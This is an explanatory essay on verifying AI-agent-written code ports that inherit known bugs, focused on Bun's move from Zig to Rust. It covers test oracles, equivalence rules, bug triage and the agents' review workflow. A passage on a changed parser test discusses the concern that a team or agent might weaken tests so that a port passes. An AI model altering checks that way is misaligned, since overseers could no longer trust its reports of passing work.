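# Verifying that an AI-written port of a large codebase preserves behaviour when the original has known bugs

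## What a port is, and what it can be checked against

A port is a translation of a program into another programming language. It should do the same job in the same way as the original. Teams port a program when the old language causes problems, such as running too slowly or permitting a kind of mistake that the team keeps making. The port then replaces the original, so any difference between the two affects people whose software was already working.

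A mechanical port translates a program file by file, keeping the same functions and data layout so that a reader can compare the old and new files side by side. A redesign starts from what the program is for and builds something new. Programmers use "rewrite" loosely for both. TypeScript's *Why a port instead of a rewrite?* explains the choice the team behind TypeScript, Microsoft's typed dialect of JavaScript, made when it moved its compiler to the language Go. A port is faster but tends to carry over the old bugs and quirks, while a redesign takes much longer and introduces new ones. The team preferred the old ones because its users' code already worked around them or relied on them. Keeping the structure also made it easy to apply a fix from one compiler to the other while both were in service.

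### Why large ports were rare

For decades the standard advice was not to start a rewrite. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, cites Joel Spolsky's essay of April 2000, which called Netscape's from-scratch rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes how such projects usually went. The team estimates nine months, but by then the original has gained features that the new version also needs, so another six months of work remain. Eventually somebody pauses new features, and the team finishes after about eighteen months, if it is lucky. Mechanical ports avoided some of this but were still slow. The TypeScript team spent more than a year on its port, with little help from AI, and estimated that starting fresh would have meant replicating about 100 engineer-years of work.

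AI agents, in which a language model writes code, runs it and acts on the result in a loop, have made large ports cheaper and faster. Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in about three and a half months. The port came to over 800,000 lines, and one engineer drove most of the work. Stephen Toub, who described the project, estimated that it took about $120,000 in model usage and three weeks of his own time. He thought a team would once have needed a year or two.

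Checking has not sped up as much. Even at an optimistic 1,000 lines an hour, a reviewer would need twenty working weeks to read GitHub's new code once. In Microsoft's *Watch TypeScript creator Anders Hejlsberg on The Peterman Pod*, Hejlsberg doubts that AI translation would have spared his team from examining every line, unless its tests had covered everything perfectly.

The most closely documented of these ports is that of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that runs programs outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a drop-in replacement for Node.js, the established program for running JavaScript outside the browser. Jarred Sumner began Bun in 2021 in Zig, a low-level language. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, announced in December 2025 that it was acquiring the project. In May 2026 Sumner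 had agents port all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in eleven days because, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), memory-handling bugs kept recurring however many the team fixed. He thinks the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand, and that the team would never have spared them, but he works for Anthropic, which sells the model the agents used. It is easier to confirm that the port went into service. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

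After an AI-written port, a team has a very large new program that nobody has read in full and an old one with a list of open bugs. The team needs to know what evidence would justify saying that the new program behaves like the old one, and where it should behave differently.

### The original, the intention and the tests

Any check needs something that decides whether an output is right, which testers call an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a partial function from what a tester did and observed to true or false. It is partial because an oracle may have no verdict on some cases. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, ask what one would point to in defending an oracle's verdict. For a port, Q, there are three main candidates: the original program, P; the intended behaviour, S (for specification), whether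 or not anybody wrote it down; and the test suite, T, a finite list of inputs with an expected result for each.

P can pass every test in T and still differ from S. Suppose a shop charges 5 euros to ship a parcel weighing 20 kg or less, and 9 euros for anything heavier, with weights in whole kilograms. That price list is S. The programmer typed "less than 20" instead of "at most 20", so P charges 9 euros for a parcel of exactly 20 kg and is right about every other weight. T contains two tests, one at 3 kg and one at 25 kg, and P passes both.

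Three agents port the function. Port A keeps the comparison unchanged. The agent writing port B notices the price list in a comment and writes "at most 20". Port C mistakenly compares with 12.

| Weight | Price list (S) | Original (P) | Port A | Port B | Port C | In T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 15 kg | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | no |
| 20 kg | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | no |
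| 25 kg | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | yes |

All three ports pass T. Port A matches P on every weight, so it violates S at 20 kg. Port B matches S on every weight, so it differs from P at 20 kg. Port C overcharges for everything from 12 to 19 kg, so it matches neither the original nor the price list in that range.

If the original program has bugs, no port can both match it on every input and be correct on every input. Let P be the original, Q the port, and S(x) the set of acceptable outputs on input x. The original is wrong on the inputs W = {x : P(x) ∉ S(x)}. A port can agree with the original and be correct outside W, but if Q(x) = P(x) for some x in W, then Q is wrong there too. A known bug is a part of W that somebody has reported, and a large program will have more that nobody has found. Even outside W, producing an acceptable output may not be enough, because S(x) often has several members.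 The TypeScript team points out that its compiler can often infer more than one correct type for the same expression, and that switching between them can break a user's code. So a port can satisfy S and still do harm by differing from P where P was right.

Each of the three has a different weakness as an oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. The original, used as the oracle for parcels, is neither at 20 kg, because it accepts the wrong price, 9 euros, and rejects the right one, 5 euros. Ordinary regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken anything, also assumes that the previous version can serve as the oracle, and this assumption is a good one everywhere except W.

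S is hard to obtain. Barr and colleagues note that specifications, when they exist at all, go out of date quickly. In just over half of the 83 studies of AI-made oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. There may also be no single S. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that a system has one true oracle, because one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's, or from a user's. The shop's accountant, for example, may have budgeted for years on 9 euros at 20 kg. A team usually has only parts of S. For Bun, the behaviour of Node.js supplies a large part, and Jarred and colleagues say that Bun does not yet match it completely, so W is certainly not empty for Bun.

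The authority of a test in T depends on where its expected value came from. Suppose someone adds a test at 20 kg. If they ran the original and recorded its answer, the expected value is 9, and port B, the correct one, fails. If they took the value from the price list, it is 5, and the original fails. Mughal and Bilal class existing tests with the code as a source of authority, because the systems they reviewed treat tests as a record of what the code currently does, including its faults. They add that tests can also carry independent requirements. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) states that tests generated by recording a program's output can detect later drift but cannot reveal a fault that was already present when the output was recorded.

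Barr and colleagues report Elaine Weyuker's demanding criterion for when a set of tests is sufficient. A procedure infers a program from the tests alone, and the test set T is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to both P and S. The two parcel tests fall far short of this, since "less than k" fits them for any k from 4 to 25. Adding tests at 19, 20 and 21 kg would determine the cut-off, whether the expected values came from the price list or from the original, but only for someone who already knows that there is exactly one cut-off. If a bug makes P and S differ anywhere, no inferred program can be equivalent to both, so no test set can be adequate in Weyuker's sense. Even without the bug, deciding whether two programs are equivalent is impossible in general.

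### What counts as behaviour

It is obvious what "the same output" means for parcels, but not for a program like Bun. Running Bun produces return values and error messages, but it also writes files, sends network traffic, takes time and uses memory. Barr and colleagues count as an observation anything that a tester can discern and find significant, including database state, power consumption and heat. A port doesn't need to give off the same heat as the original, so the team has to say which observations it will compare, and on which inputs, before it can call the port "behaviour-preserving". The term then means that the port gives the same observable results as the original on every input that matters, under a stated rule for what counts as the same.

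Experience suggests that the rule should cover more than documented behaviour. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* discusses an observation by Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, that once an interface has enough users, somebody depends on everything it observably does, whether or not it is documented. For example, programmers often rely on the order in which a hash table (a common way of storing items for quick lookup) lists its contents, despite reading warnings not to. A port that replaces the old language's hash table with the new one's may change that order even if every line is translated correctly. The TypeScript team found that Wright's observation held for its compiler. As far as the team could tell, every optimisation, limitation and bug had some project relying on it.

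Other observations should change, because changing them is the reason to port. TypeScript's new compiler typically completes full builds 8 to 12 times faster than the old one. When Sumner bundled the same 60-module project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version of Bun used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. A rule that compared only the finished bundles would miss that improvement.

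A change in one category can also cause a change in another. One of Bun's tests gives the parser a configuration file with tables nested 25,000 deep and checks that it reports an error instead of crashing. The Rust version needed less stack space, the working memory that nested calls use, so it parsed the file and the test failed. A change in memory use, which a team might well have left out of its rule, had made the parser succeed where the test expected an error. Most users would call that an improvement.

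### Memory faults and what the Rust compiler checks

A program in Zig or C must give back, or "free", each block of memory it requests once it has finished with it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defines the usual mistakes. Use after free means using a block after freeing it, when another part of the program may already have stored something else there. Double free means freeing the same block twice. A leak is a block that the program never frees, so its memory use grows. Another mistake is out-of-bounds access, which means reading or writing past the end of a block. The mistakes other than leaks can crash the program, corrupt its data or let an attacker in, and they are undefined behaviour, which means the language does not specify the result. On some inputs, therefore, a port has no P(x) to match, because the original may behave differently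 from one run to the next.

Bun is unusually exposed to such faults. JavaScript reclaims memory automatically, while the Zig code around it freed memory by hand, and the two had to be consistent wherever they met. In one bug on Sumner's list, a JavaScript program copying data out of a buffer could pass an object where Bun needed a number, and Bun would call the program's own function to convert it. If that function shrank the buffer, Bun read past the new end. Sumner gives thirteen such bugs as a small sample of those fixed in one release, including four uses after free and five leaks. The team was already running its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit and feeding Bun machine-generated inputs around the clock, but both methods find a fault only when the faulty code runs.

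Rust does much of this checking at compile time. Each value has one owner, and when the owner goes out of scope, a mechanism called Drop runs the cleanup code automatically. The compiler also rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the value it refers to. Ordinary Rust therefore prevents use after free and double free before the program runs. Drop makes leaks rarer but does not rule them out. The compiler usually cannot know what an index will be, so it inserts a runtime check that stops the program if the index is too large. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux left these checks out, so a bad index that silently read or wrote past the end in those releases now stops the program.

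These guarantees do not fully cover blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot verify, such as following a pointer that came from C++. About 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks when Sumner wrote, and a fifth of Bun before the port was C++, which the Rust compiler does not examine. The larger limitation for a port is that the compiler does not compare the new code with the original. It cannot check whether a 20 kg parcel still costs what it used to, and it would accept ports A, B and C.

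## What should be preserved when the original is wrong

For a parcel of exactly 20 kg, port A charges 9 euros like the original, and port B charges the correct 5. Which port is better depends on what the team wants. The team should decide that before the agents start, because they need instructions for handling any line that looks wrong. For Bun, Sumner wanted a mechanical port with as few changes in behaviour as possible.

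### Three rules a team can adopt

The simplest rule is strict equivalence, which requires Q(x) = P(x) for every input x that matters, bugs included. Port A satisfies it and port B does not. The check can be automated and doesn't require the team to know S, because the team runs both programs on the same inputs and treats every difference as an error in the port. But a port can satisfy strict equivalence and still overcharge customers or keep a security hole that the team already knows about.

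A team that wants the known bugs gone can make an exception for them. Let K be the set of inputs on which the team knows the original to be wrong. The rule then has two parts:

- Q(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in K
- Q(x) = P(x) for every other x

With K = {20 kg}, port B satisfies this rule and port A fails it. Port C, which overcharges from 12 kg, fails both this rule and strict equivalence. For each known bug, the team now has to establish the right result and exactly which inputs the bug affects, which a comparison alone can't show.

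The extent of a bug is often hard to establish, because users report the case that went wrong for them. Users had reported that Bun's check for whether a file exists crashed on Windows if the path was between 49,151 and 98,302 characters long. *Fix panic converting over-long Windows paths to UTF-16* (robobun, 2026), a change submitted by Bun's bot account after the port, explains the cause. Bun accepted any path of up to 98,302 bytes in UTF-8, an encoding in which an English letter takes one byte. It then converted the path to UTF-16, the encoding Windows uses, and wrote the result into a fixed-size buffer, which held 49,151 units for some file operations and only 32,767 for others. A path of 98,302 English letters passes the length check but needs 98,302 units, more than either buffer holds.

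Creating a directory could therefore fail on a 40,000-character path, which is outside the range in the report. If the team had copied K from the report, its rule would have required the port to keep overflowing the smaller buffer. A K that is too wide can hide new bugs in the port. Many non-English characters take three bytes in UTF-8 but only one unit in UTF-16, so a path of 90,152 bytes can need just 30,152 units, and Bun ought to handle it normally. If the team had excused every path longer than 49,151 bytes, nobody comparing the two versions would have checked whether the port broke such paths. robobun added a test for this case.

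Neither of these rules works where the original has undefined behaviour. Suppose the shop's program looks prices up in an array with entries for 0 to 100 kg, and a clerk types 500. In C, or in Zig compiled without bounds checks, the program reads whatever is in memory beyond the array. It might charge 9 euros or 4 million, or crash, so there is no single P(500) for the port to match.

For such inputs, the port should refine the original. Let R_P(x) be the set of results that the language permits the original to give on input x, and R_Q(x) the same for the port. The port refines the original if R_Q(x) ⊆ R_P(x) for every x, meaning that the port never does anything the original was not permitted to do. Where the original has exactly one permitted result, the port must give the same result. Where the original's behaviour is undefined, R_P(x) contains every possible result, so the port may stop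 with a clear error. Refinement need not hold in reverse. For example, the original doesn't refine a port that always stops at 500 kg, because the original might do something else.

Refinement allows too much on undefined inputs. For example, a port that ships the 500 kg parcel for free also refines the original. A team needs to specify the behaviour it wants on those inputs, usually a correct answer or a clean error. It can also combine refinement with the exception for known bugs by requiring R_Q(x) ⊆ S(x) on K and R_Q(x) ⊆ R_P(x) everywhere else.

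The harder requirement is knowing where the original's behaviour is undefined. Tests can only find examples of undefined behaviour, even with a memory-error detector running, while a proof can cover every input. Whether behaviour is undefined can also depend on how the team compiled the original. Bun's Zig releases for Windows kept their bounds checks, so an out-of-bounds index had the defined result of stopping the program. The same source compiled for macOS and Linux had undefined behaviour on the same input, so for refinement the two kinds of build count as different originals.

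### Differences that nobody expected

The known bugs account for only some of the inputs on which the original is wrong. On the others, the team believes the original is right. If the port happens to be correct on one of those inputs, its output differs from the original's, and in a comparison this looks just like a regression.

Suppose no customer has ever complained about the 20 kg price, so K is empty. Comparing port B with the original shows one difference, at 20 kg, where the price went from 9 euros to 5. Comparing port C with the original shows differences from 12 to 19 kg, where the price went from 5 euros to 9. Someone who has never seen the price list can't tell which port has the mistake. For any difference, the port may have broken something or fixed something, both programs may be wrong in different ways, or both results may be acceptable. Only S can separate these cases, so someone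 has to check every unexpected difference against the specification or ask whoever remembers what the program was for.

Bun's team can often consult other programs. Bun's test runner, for example, imitates Jest, an established JavaScript testing tool. When checking whether a list contains a value, Bun used to treat NaN, the JavaScript value for an invalid number, as equal to itself, but Jest does not. Jarred and colleagues list the correction among the fixes in version 1.4. A user's test that expects to find NaN in a list containing it used to pass and now fails. With Jest as S, this change is a fix, but that user could reasonably report it as a regression.

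If the port reproduces an unreported bug, comparisons with the original show no difference, and the bug goes unnoticed until something around it changes.

### An inherited error that the port made reachable

This happened in Bun's module resolver, which finds the file that each import in a program refers to. The resolver stores each long filename once, in a global list that other code can refer to. When the list is full, further names go into overflow blocks. According to Sumner, each overflow block in the Zig code held 2,048 names, a quarter of the main list's size. The agent writing the Rust version set the block size to 64 instead, with a comment describing it as a placeholder until a later phase of the port supplied the real value. The block size was still 64 when users began running the Rust version.

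Sumner gives the effect on the maximum number of names as a drop from 8.4 million to 270,272. Both figures fit a table with room for 4,095 overflow blocks:

- original: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names
- port: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

The Zig code also contained an off-by-one error. It had a table of 4,095 blocks, at positions 0 to 4,094, and once those were full it used `ptrs[4095]`, which is just past the end. The port reproduced this line. In the original, the mistake mattered only after a program stored about 8.4 million names, but about 270,000 were enough in the port, and real projects have that many.

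| Names stored | Zig on macOS and Linux | Zig on Windows | Rust port before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 270,272 | works | works | works |
| 270,273 to 8,394,752 | works | works | stops |
| more than 8,394,752 | writes past the end | stops | stops |

The port breaks all three rules in the middle row, because it stops where the original has one defined and correct result. The port is acceptable in the bottom row. On Windows it does what the original did, and on macOS and Linux the original's behaviour was undefined, so stopping is a refinement of it.

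If the agent had written 2,048, the port would have behaved like the original in the top two rows, and nobody would have noticed `ptrs[4095]`. A tester running the two versions side by side would have needed a project with more than 8.4 million long filenames to expose the inherited error. It came to light only because the port introduced a second mistake, which lowered that threshold by a factor of 31. A bounds check limited the damage by stopping Bun at the bad write. Without it, Bun would have overwritten the memory next to the table, and the symptom might have appeared much later in unrelated code.

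The rules also lead to different repairs. Under strict equivalence, the team should restore the 2,048 and leave the off-by-one alone. Under a rule that makes an exception for known bugs, the team should restore the 2,048 and correct the off-by-one, because that bug became known when it crashed somebody's project and its inputs now belong in K. K grows while the port is under way, so the team needs to keep a dated record of it. Otherwise it becomes too easy to add an input to K after the port has got it wrong.

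Published accounts of this bug give different impressions of whether the port introduced it. Sumner lists it among the port's 19 known regressions. Changelog's *Bun fixes DNS, fetch, Windows paths, and GC safety* (2026), an outside digest of changes to Bun, says the fix removed a crash that occurred when the filename store outgrew "the old hard limit". A reader of the digest would assume the bug predated the port.

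### A test that depended on the old stack

The port failed Bun's test on deeply nested TOML, a format for configuration files, because it could parse all 25,000 levels. According to its title, the test checks that the parser throws an error on deeply nested tables "instead of crashing", so its purpose was to make sure that Bun survives a file too deep for its stack. The test needed a depth that would exhaust the stack, and 25,000 levels did so with the Zig parser, but the parser was never supposed to have a limit at that depth. On a sensible reading of the intention, S(x) for this file contains both the correctly parsed tables and the error, and excludes only a crash or a wrong result. The port therefore satisfied S even though it violated strict equivalence.

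Bun's team raised the depth to 200,000. When a critic on the forum Hacker News accused the team of changing tests to make them pass, Jarred Sumner replied that 25,000 levels no longer filled the 18 MB stack on Windows. The old number depended closely on how much stack the old program used. If all 18 MB are available, 25,000 levels fill them only if each level takes more than about 720 bytes, while 200,000 levels need only about 90 bytes each. The new test still depends on the parser's stack use, but with much more room to spare. A test without this dependence would keep increasing the depth until the parser reports an error, and check that it never crashes or returns a wrong result on the way.

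The edit was reasonable, but an outsider reading the list of changed tests cannot easily distinguish it from a team weakening a test that its port couldn't pass. The change therefore has to come with an explanation, which should also mention who might notice. For example, a program that relied on the error to reject very deeply nested files from strangers will now receive some of them as data, and may then exhaust its own stack while walking through the tables.

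### Fixing bugs later or during the port

Most of the disagreement about known bugs is over when to fix them. A team can aim for strict equivalence first and fix the bugs in the new language afterwards, or it can let the agents fix bugs as they translate.

The best argument for porting first and fixing bugs later is that it keeps differences rare. If the port is supposed to match the original everywhere, each difference is a reason to look for a mistake. If agents fix bugs as they port, the comparison also turns up hundreds of intended differences, and a reviewer who has just approved fifty of them may well approve a regression too. A written list of intended differences helps, but somebody has to check that each entry is correct and covers only the intended change.

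Porting before fixing bugs also keeps the new code comparable with the old. Henriksson, in *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics*, describes around 40 attempts to port scientific software to Rust with AI agents. Under the rules for most of them, each original function became exactly one Rust function with the same logic, and agents were not to add functions of their own. Work on speed and tidying up began only after the output matched the original's, first on synthetic data and then on real data. Henriksson's reason is that an early mistranslation affects the design of everything that comes after it. In earlier attempts with looser instructions, agents had replaced algorithms with naive ones and stretched functions to serve several purposes. Henriksson considers 35 of the ports ready for early adopters, though he still expects translation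 bugs in them. He did not run a matching set of ports in which the agents fixed bugs as they went, so the results show that porting first is workable, but not that it is better.

Separate fixes are also easier to test. In one round of hardening after Bun's port, Sumner made 73 changes, each in its own commit, and wrote regression tests for 55 of them. He checked that each test failed on the released version of Bun and passed on the new code, which showed that the change made the test pass. This would have been much harder to show for a fix made within a million lines of newly translated code.

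Even a fix for an obvious bug can break something. robobun's first attempt at the Windows path crash rejected over-long paths at the point where Bun first receives them. This changed the error from the file-watching feature, which already handled long paths and had its own error message identifying the feature. An existing test failed, and robobun moved the check to the individual file operations. Fixing the crash therefore required a decision about each operation. The existence check now returns "false", since Windows cannot have a file with such a name, while copying a file or creating a directory gives a name-too-long error. If an agent had made those decisions in passing during the port, the team might never have known about them.

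The last argument for waiting is Hyrum's law, Wright's observation that somebody will depend on everything a widely used program does, including its bugs. The shop's accountant who budgets on 9 euros at 20 kg is one such user, and so is anyone whose tests relied on Bun finding NaN in a list. A port that changes such behaviour breaks those users' software at the same time as it changes everything else, so they can't easily tell whether the cause is a deliberate fix or a translation error.

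Hyrum's law predicts that somebody will object, but not how many people will or how much they would lose, so it doesn't settle how much weight those users should get. Feathers says in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users generally complain quickly when compatibility breaks, but that their complaints can force a project to keep compatibility it never wanted. A team that applied the law without limit could not port at all, because any port changes timing and memory use, and somebody may depend on those.

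A better question is what users could have built on the faulty behaviour. Hardly anyone relies on a crash, or on a leak that eventually uses up the machine's memory, but a consistent wrong answer is much easier to rely on. Bun's later releases show two ways of dealing with such cases. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) reports that certain objects in bundled code accept assignments that real JavaScript modules would refuse. The team kept this behaviour as the default, added an option for the correct behaviour, and announced that the option would become the default in a future release. The same version changed how Bun checks the identity of a secure server. Bun had been checking the server's certificate against a name that the program could set in a request header, and in some programs that name comes from an outside user. The team switched to the safe behaviour at once because the old default was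 insecure, and the potential harm justified breaking programs that relied on it.

One argument for fixing faults during the port is that removing them may be the reason for porting. Bun moved to Rust to get rid of memory faults, and an agent would have had to write unsafe code deliberately to reproduce a use after free. Rust's automatic cleanup also removed several leaks in Bun's error handling without anybody deciding to fix them. Henriksson made an exception for memory management as well, telling his agents that functions for allocating and freeing memory need not correspond one to one. So "port first" can apply in full only to faults in a program's logic.

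Delay also hurts the people affected by the bugs. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had encountered memory leaks and a database connection pool that did not recover after a virtual machine paused and resumed. It launched a public service on the unreleased Rust version because of that version's test results. A Prisma engineer quoted by Sumner says the company had tested it against the same failures. A port that preserved those faults would not have helped Prisma.

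Bugs left to be fixed later may also never get fixed. The R Blog's *Reducing the Backlog of Open Bug Reports* (2025) describes how the R statistics language project cut its open reports by about a quarter in two months, but only with outside funding. Urgent bugs that are easy to reproduce usually get fixed quickly in R. Others can stay open for a long time, and as the backlog grows, the real bugs in it become harder to find.

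On balance, it seems right to port errors of logic unchanged and fix them afterwards, provided that the team records which bugs it is carrying over. Memory faults can be removed during the port, and a known security hole should be fixed before release. Some bugs are best fixed before the port begins. For example, someone had written a fix for the Windows path crash in Zig, but the team had not merged it, and after the port Bun no longer compiled the files it changed. robobun had to rewrite the fix in Rust, following much the same design. If the team had merged the Zig fix first, the original would have handled those inputs correctly, and an ordinary comparison would have checked that the port did too.

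### Turning bug reports into runnable cases

To carry bugs over knowingly, a team needs to know which ones it has. It can start with the issue tracker, the public list where users report problems. Prose reports are poor evidence about a port because nobody can run them, so the team should copy the open reports on the day the port starts and turn each into a small program with an input, any special conditions, and the expected result. It should also note where the expected result comes from, such as a specification or the behaviour of Node.js.

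Each case then runs on the original and on the port, with one of four outcomes:

| Original | Port | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| shows the reported fault | shows the same fault | preserved |
| shows the reported fault | gives an acceptable result | fixed |
| shows the reported fault | goes wrong in a different way | changed |
| does not show the fault | any result | not reproducible |

The team has to run the test case for a bug fix on the original first, because a pass on the port is evidence of a fix only if the same case fails on the original. If the case passes on the original and fails on the port, the team has accidentally found a regression.

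The Windows path crash counts as preserved at the time of the merge, because both versions crashed. robobun tested the example from the old report and lengths on either side of its limits, including 49,150, 49,151, 98,302 and 98,303 characters. The off-by-one in the resolver would count as changed on macOS and Linux, where a silent write past the end became a crash. "Changed" should be a separate category because users may see new behaviour even though the underlying fault is old. The change can be an improvement, as it was here, or it can turn a harmless bug into an outage.

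Faults that appear only sometimes need repeated runs. A report filed against Bun 1.2.23, when Bun was still written in Zig, described crashes in a program that imported many files in a loop while some of them failed to build. In a later change to the Rust code, Bun's developers wrote a similar script and ran it while forcing frequent garbage collection, which reclaims memory. The scenario still crashed the port in all three runs without the fix, and the script finished in all three runs with it.

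Three clean runs are weak evidence that an intermittent fault is gone. If a fault causes a crash with probability p on each run, three crashes in a row have probability p³, which is about 5% when p is 0.37. Three crashes therefore make it likely that p is at least 0.37. But if p is 0.37, a program that still has the fault will get through three runs without crashing about a quarter of the time (0.63³ ≈ 0.25), and through seven runs about 4% of the time. Bun's developers had stronger evidence than the three runs alone, because they had traced the cause and written a separate test for it. A team sorting hundreds of old reports won't have traced every cause, so it should run intermittent cases more than three times.

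Preserved bugs should stay in the test suite. Sumner mentioned in a Hacker News reply that the merge added five new tests, marked as skipped or to-do, to track known bugs in the port that had no test before. A skipped test records the bug but does not run, so nobody learns when the behaviour changes. A commenter in the same discussion suggested marking tests as expected to fail. Such a test runs every time, so the team can see when it starts passing and the record needs updating.

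### What Bun's counts cover

Building this record for Bun would be a large job. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, counted 11,304 issues for Bun in early September 2026. Of these, 6,925 were labelled "bug" and 2,481 "crash". The label "needs triage", which marks reports nobody has sorted yet, was on 2,388 issues, while only 209 were labelled "confirmed bug". The totals include both open and closed issues, so they don't show how many bugs were outstanding.

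They are also too low. GitHub, the site that hosts Bun's code, numbers issues, proposed changes and discussions in a single sequence, and the notes for Bun 1.4 refer to a proposed change numbered 37,726. The index contains 22,477 issues and proposed changes, and discussions probably don't account for the other 15,000. Still, the proportions give an idea of the work involved. For every issue that somebody had labelled as a confirmed bug, about eleven were waiting for someone to sort them.

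The open reports are not a fair sample of the program's bugs, either. If Bun's tracker works as R's does, developers fix the easily reproduced bugs first, so the reports that stay open are disproportionately hard to run. A team that builds K from open reports should expect to mark many cases "not reproducible". It should publish that number too, because a port that fixed 50 out of 60 reproducible bugs looks less impressive if the team could never get another 400 reports to run.

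Bun has published one number of this kind. In July 2026 Sumner wrote that version 1.4.0 had so far fixed 128 bugs that reproduce in 1.3.14, the last Zig version, ranging from memory leaks and crashes to help text in the wrong colour. This is a useful but limited count of the "fixed" row, because it includes only bugs that appear in the old version. It does not measure how faithful the translation was. By July the team had spent almost two months improving the Rust code after the merge, and the 128 include fixes from that work, such as repairs that followed better leak detection. If all 128 had come from the translation itself, they would be departures from strict equivalence.

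The notes for version 1.4, published in August, give a much larger figure of over 2,900 issues fixed, but they count from version 1.3.0 and so include months of fixes that the team made and released in Zig. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable. Version 1.4.1 followed fifteen days later with another 202 fixes. Those bugs may have come from the Zig code, the port or features added since, and the total is not broken down by source.

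None of these figures covers the "preserved" row. Sumner does not give the number of bug reports that were open when the port began, or how many of them still reproduce in 1.4.0, so the 128 could be most of Bun's known bugs or a small fraction.

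## How AI agents write and review a port

Agents translated all of Bun, and other agents reviewed the translation, before any of it could run. Until then, the only evidence that the port matched the original came from agents reading code. The value of that evidence depends on what the reviewers could see and whether they overlook the same things as the agents that wrote the code.

Sumner ran the port as about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code. Most used a loop in which one agent did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The work produced 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes, in eleven days. At Anthropic's prices for outside customers, the job would have cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of Zig.

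### From a porting guide to a passing test suite

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion, which Gergely puts at about 600 lines. The guide banned the popular Rust libraries for networking and concurrency because Bun has its own event loop, the code that waits for events and runs the right handler for each. Agents could reorder steps when Rust's compiler rejected the original order, but they had to leave a comment marked "PORT NOTE" for anyone comparing the two versions. *Bun Is Being Ported From Zig to Rust* (2026) describes two more markers, for unfinished work and for performance, which later agents could find with a text search.

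Memory needed a separate document. A pointer in Zig does not record which part of the program must free the memory it points to, and Rust code has to make that explicit. Sumner therefore had agents trace every field of every data structure and propose a lifetime (how long the value stays valid) for the difficult ones. Two reviewers checked each proposal, and the results went into a table. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis that relied partly on AI agents, counts 2,253 rows in the table, each citing evidence in the source. The translating agents had to look up their file in this table so that two agents working on files that share a structure would not make incompatible decisions about which code frees it. Sumner read over the guide and the table himself.

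Sumner then tried the process on three files. For each, one agent wrote the Rust, two compared it with the Zig and with both documents, and one made corrections. When he started the same workflow on all 1,448 files, it went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded everyone's uncommitted changes. He banned those commands, along with slow ones such as compiling, and divided the agents among four working copies.

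The translation peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the commit history, found a median gap of nine seconds between commits across the whole port, which is far too short to build the program each time.

Compiling came next. Bun had been a single unit in Zig, but Sumner wanted about 100 Rust packages, called crates, which cannot depend on one another in a circle. After agents removed the circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow ran the compiler on each crate, saved the errors grouped by file, and assigned them from a queue, again with two reviewers and a fixer. Gergely estimates that clearing the queue took about twelve hours, mostly while the team slept.

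Once the program compiled, agents repaired its linking errors, but it then crashed as soon as it started. They worked through the saved crash reports one Bun command at a time until the test command ran. The test suite needed no translation because it was already in TypeScript. Agents ran about 100 test files at a time, fixed what failed, and then moved to the project's build servers, where the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the tests had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

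### Adversarial review

Sumner calls the checking step adversarial review. The reviewer is a second instance of the model with its own context, the text a model has available when it answers. It doesn't receive the first agent's reasoning, and it is told to assume the code is wrong and find out why. Sumner thinks an agent that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted, much as a human programmer is, so he never let the same agent do both jobs.

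One bug that this caught was in the code that closes the pipes carrying another program's output to Bun on Windows. Bun leaves the closing to libuv, a C library for input and output that happens in the background. The Rust version held each pipe in a `Box`, a pointer that owns a block of memory and frees it automatically when the surrounding block of code ends. The faulty line was `pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)`, and it would have gone wrong as follows:

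1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe. libuv keeps the pipe's address and returns at once, leaving the rest for the next turn of the event loop.
2. The block of code ends, so Rust frees the pipe's memory.
3. On the next turn, libuv uses the address it kept, which is a use after free.
4. libuv calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory again, a double free.

The compiler accepted the line because the pipe's address had been passed to C code. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe).close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)`. AkitaOnRails explains that, despite the name, nothing leaks. The call exempts the memory from Rust's automatic cleanup, and `on_pipe_close` frees it later. Zig has no automatic cleanup at the end of a block, so the equivalent Zig line would not have freed the pipe early. The reviewing model was given only the changed lines, but those were enough to find the bug given its knowledge of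 how libuv closes handles.

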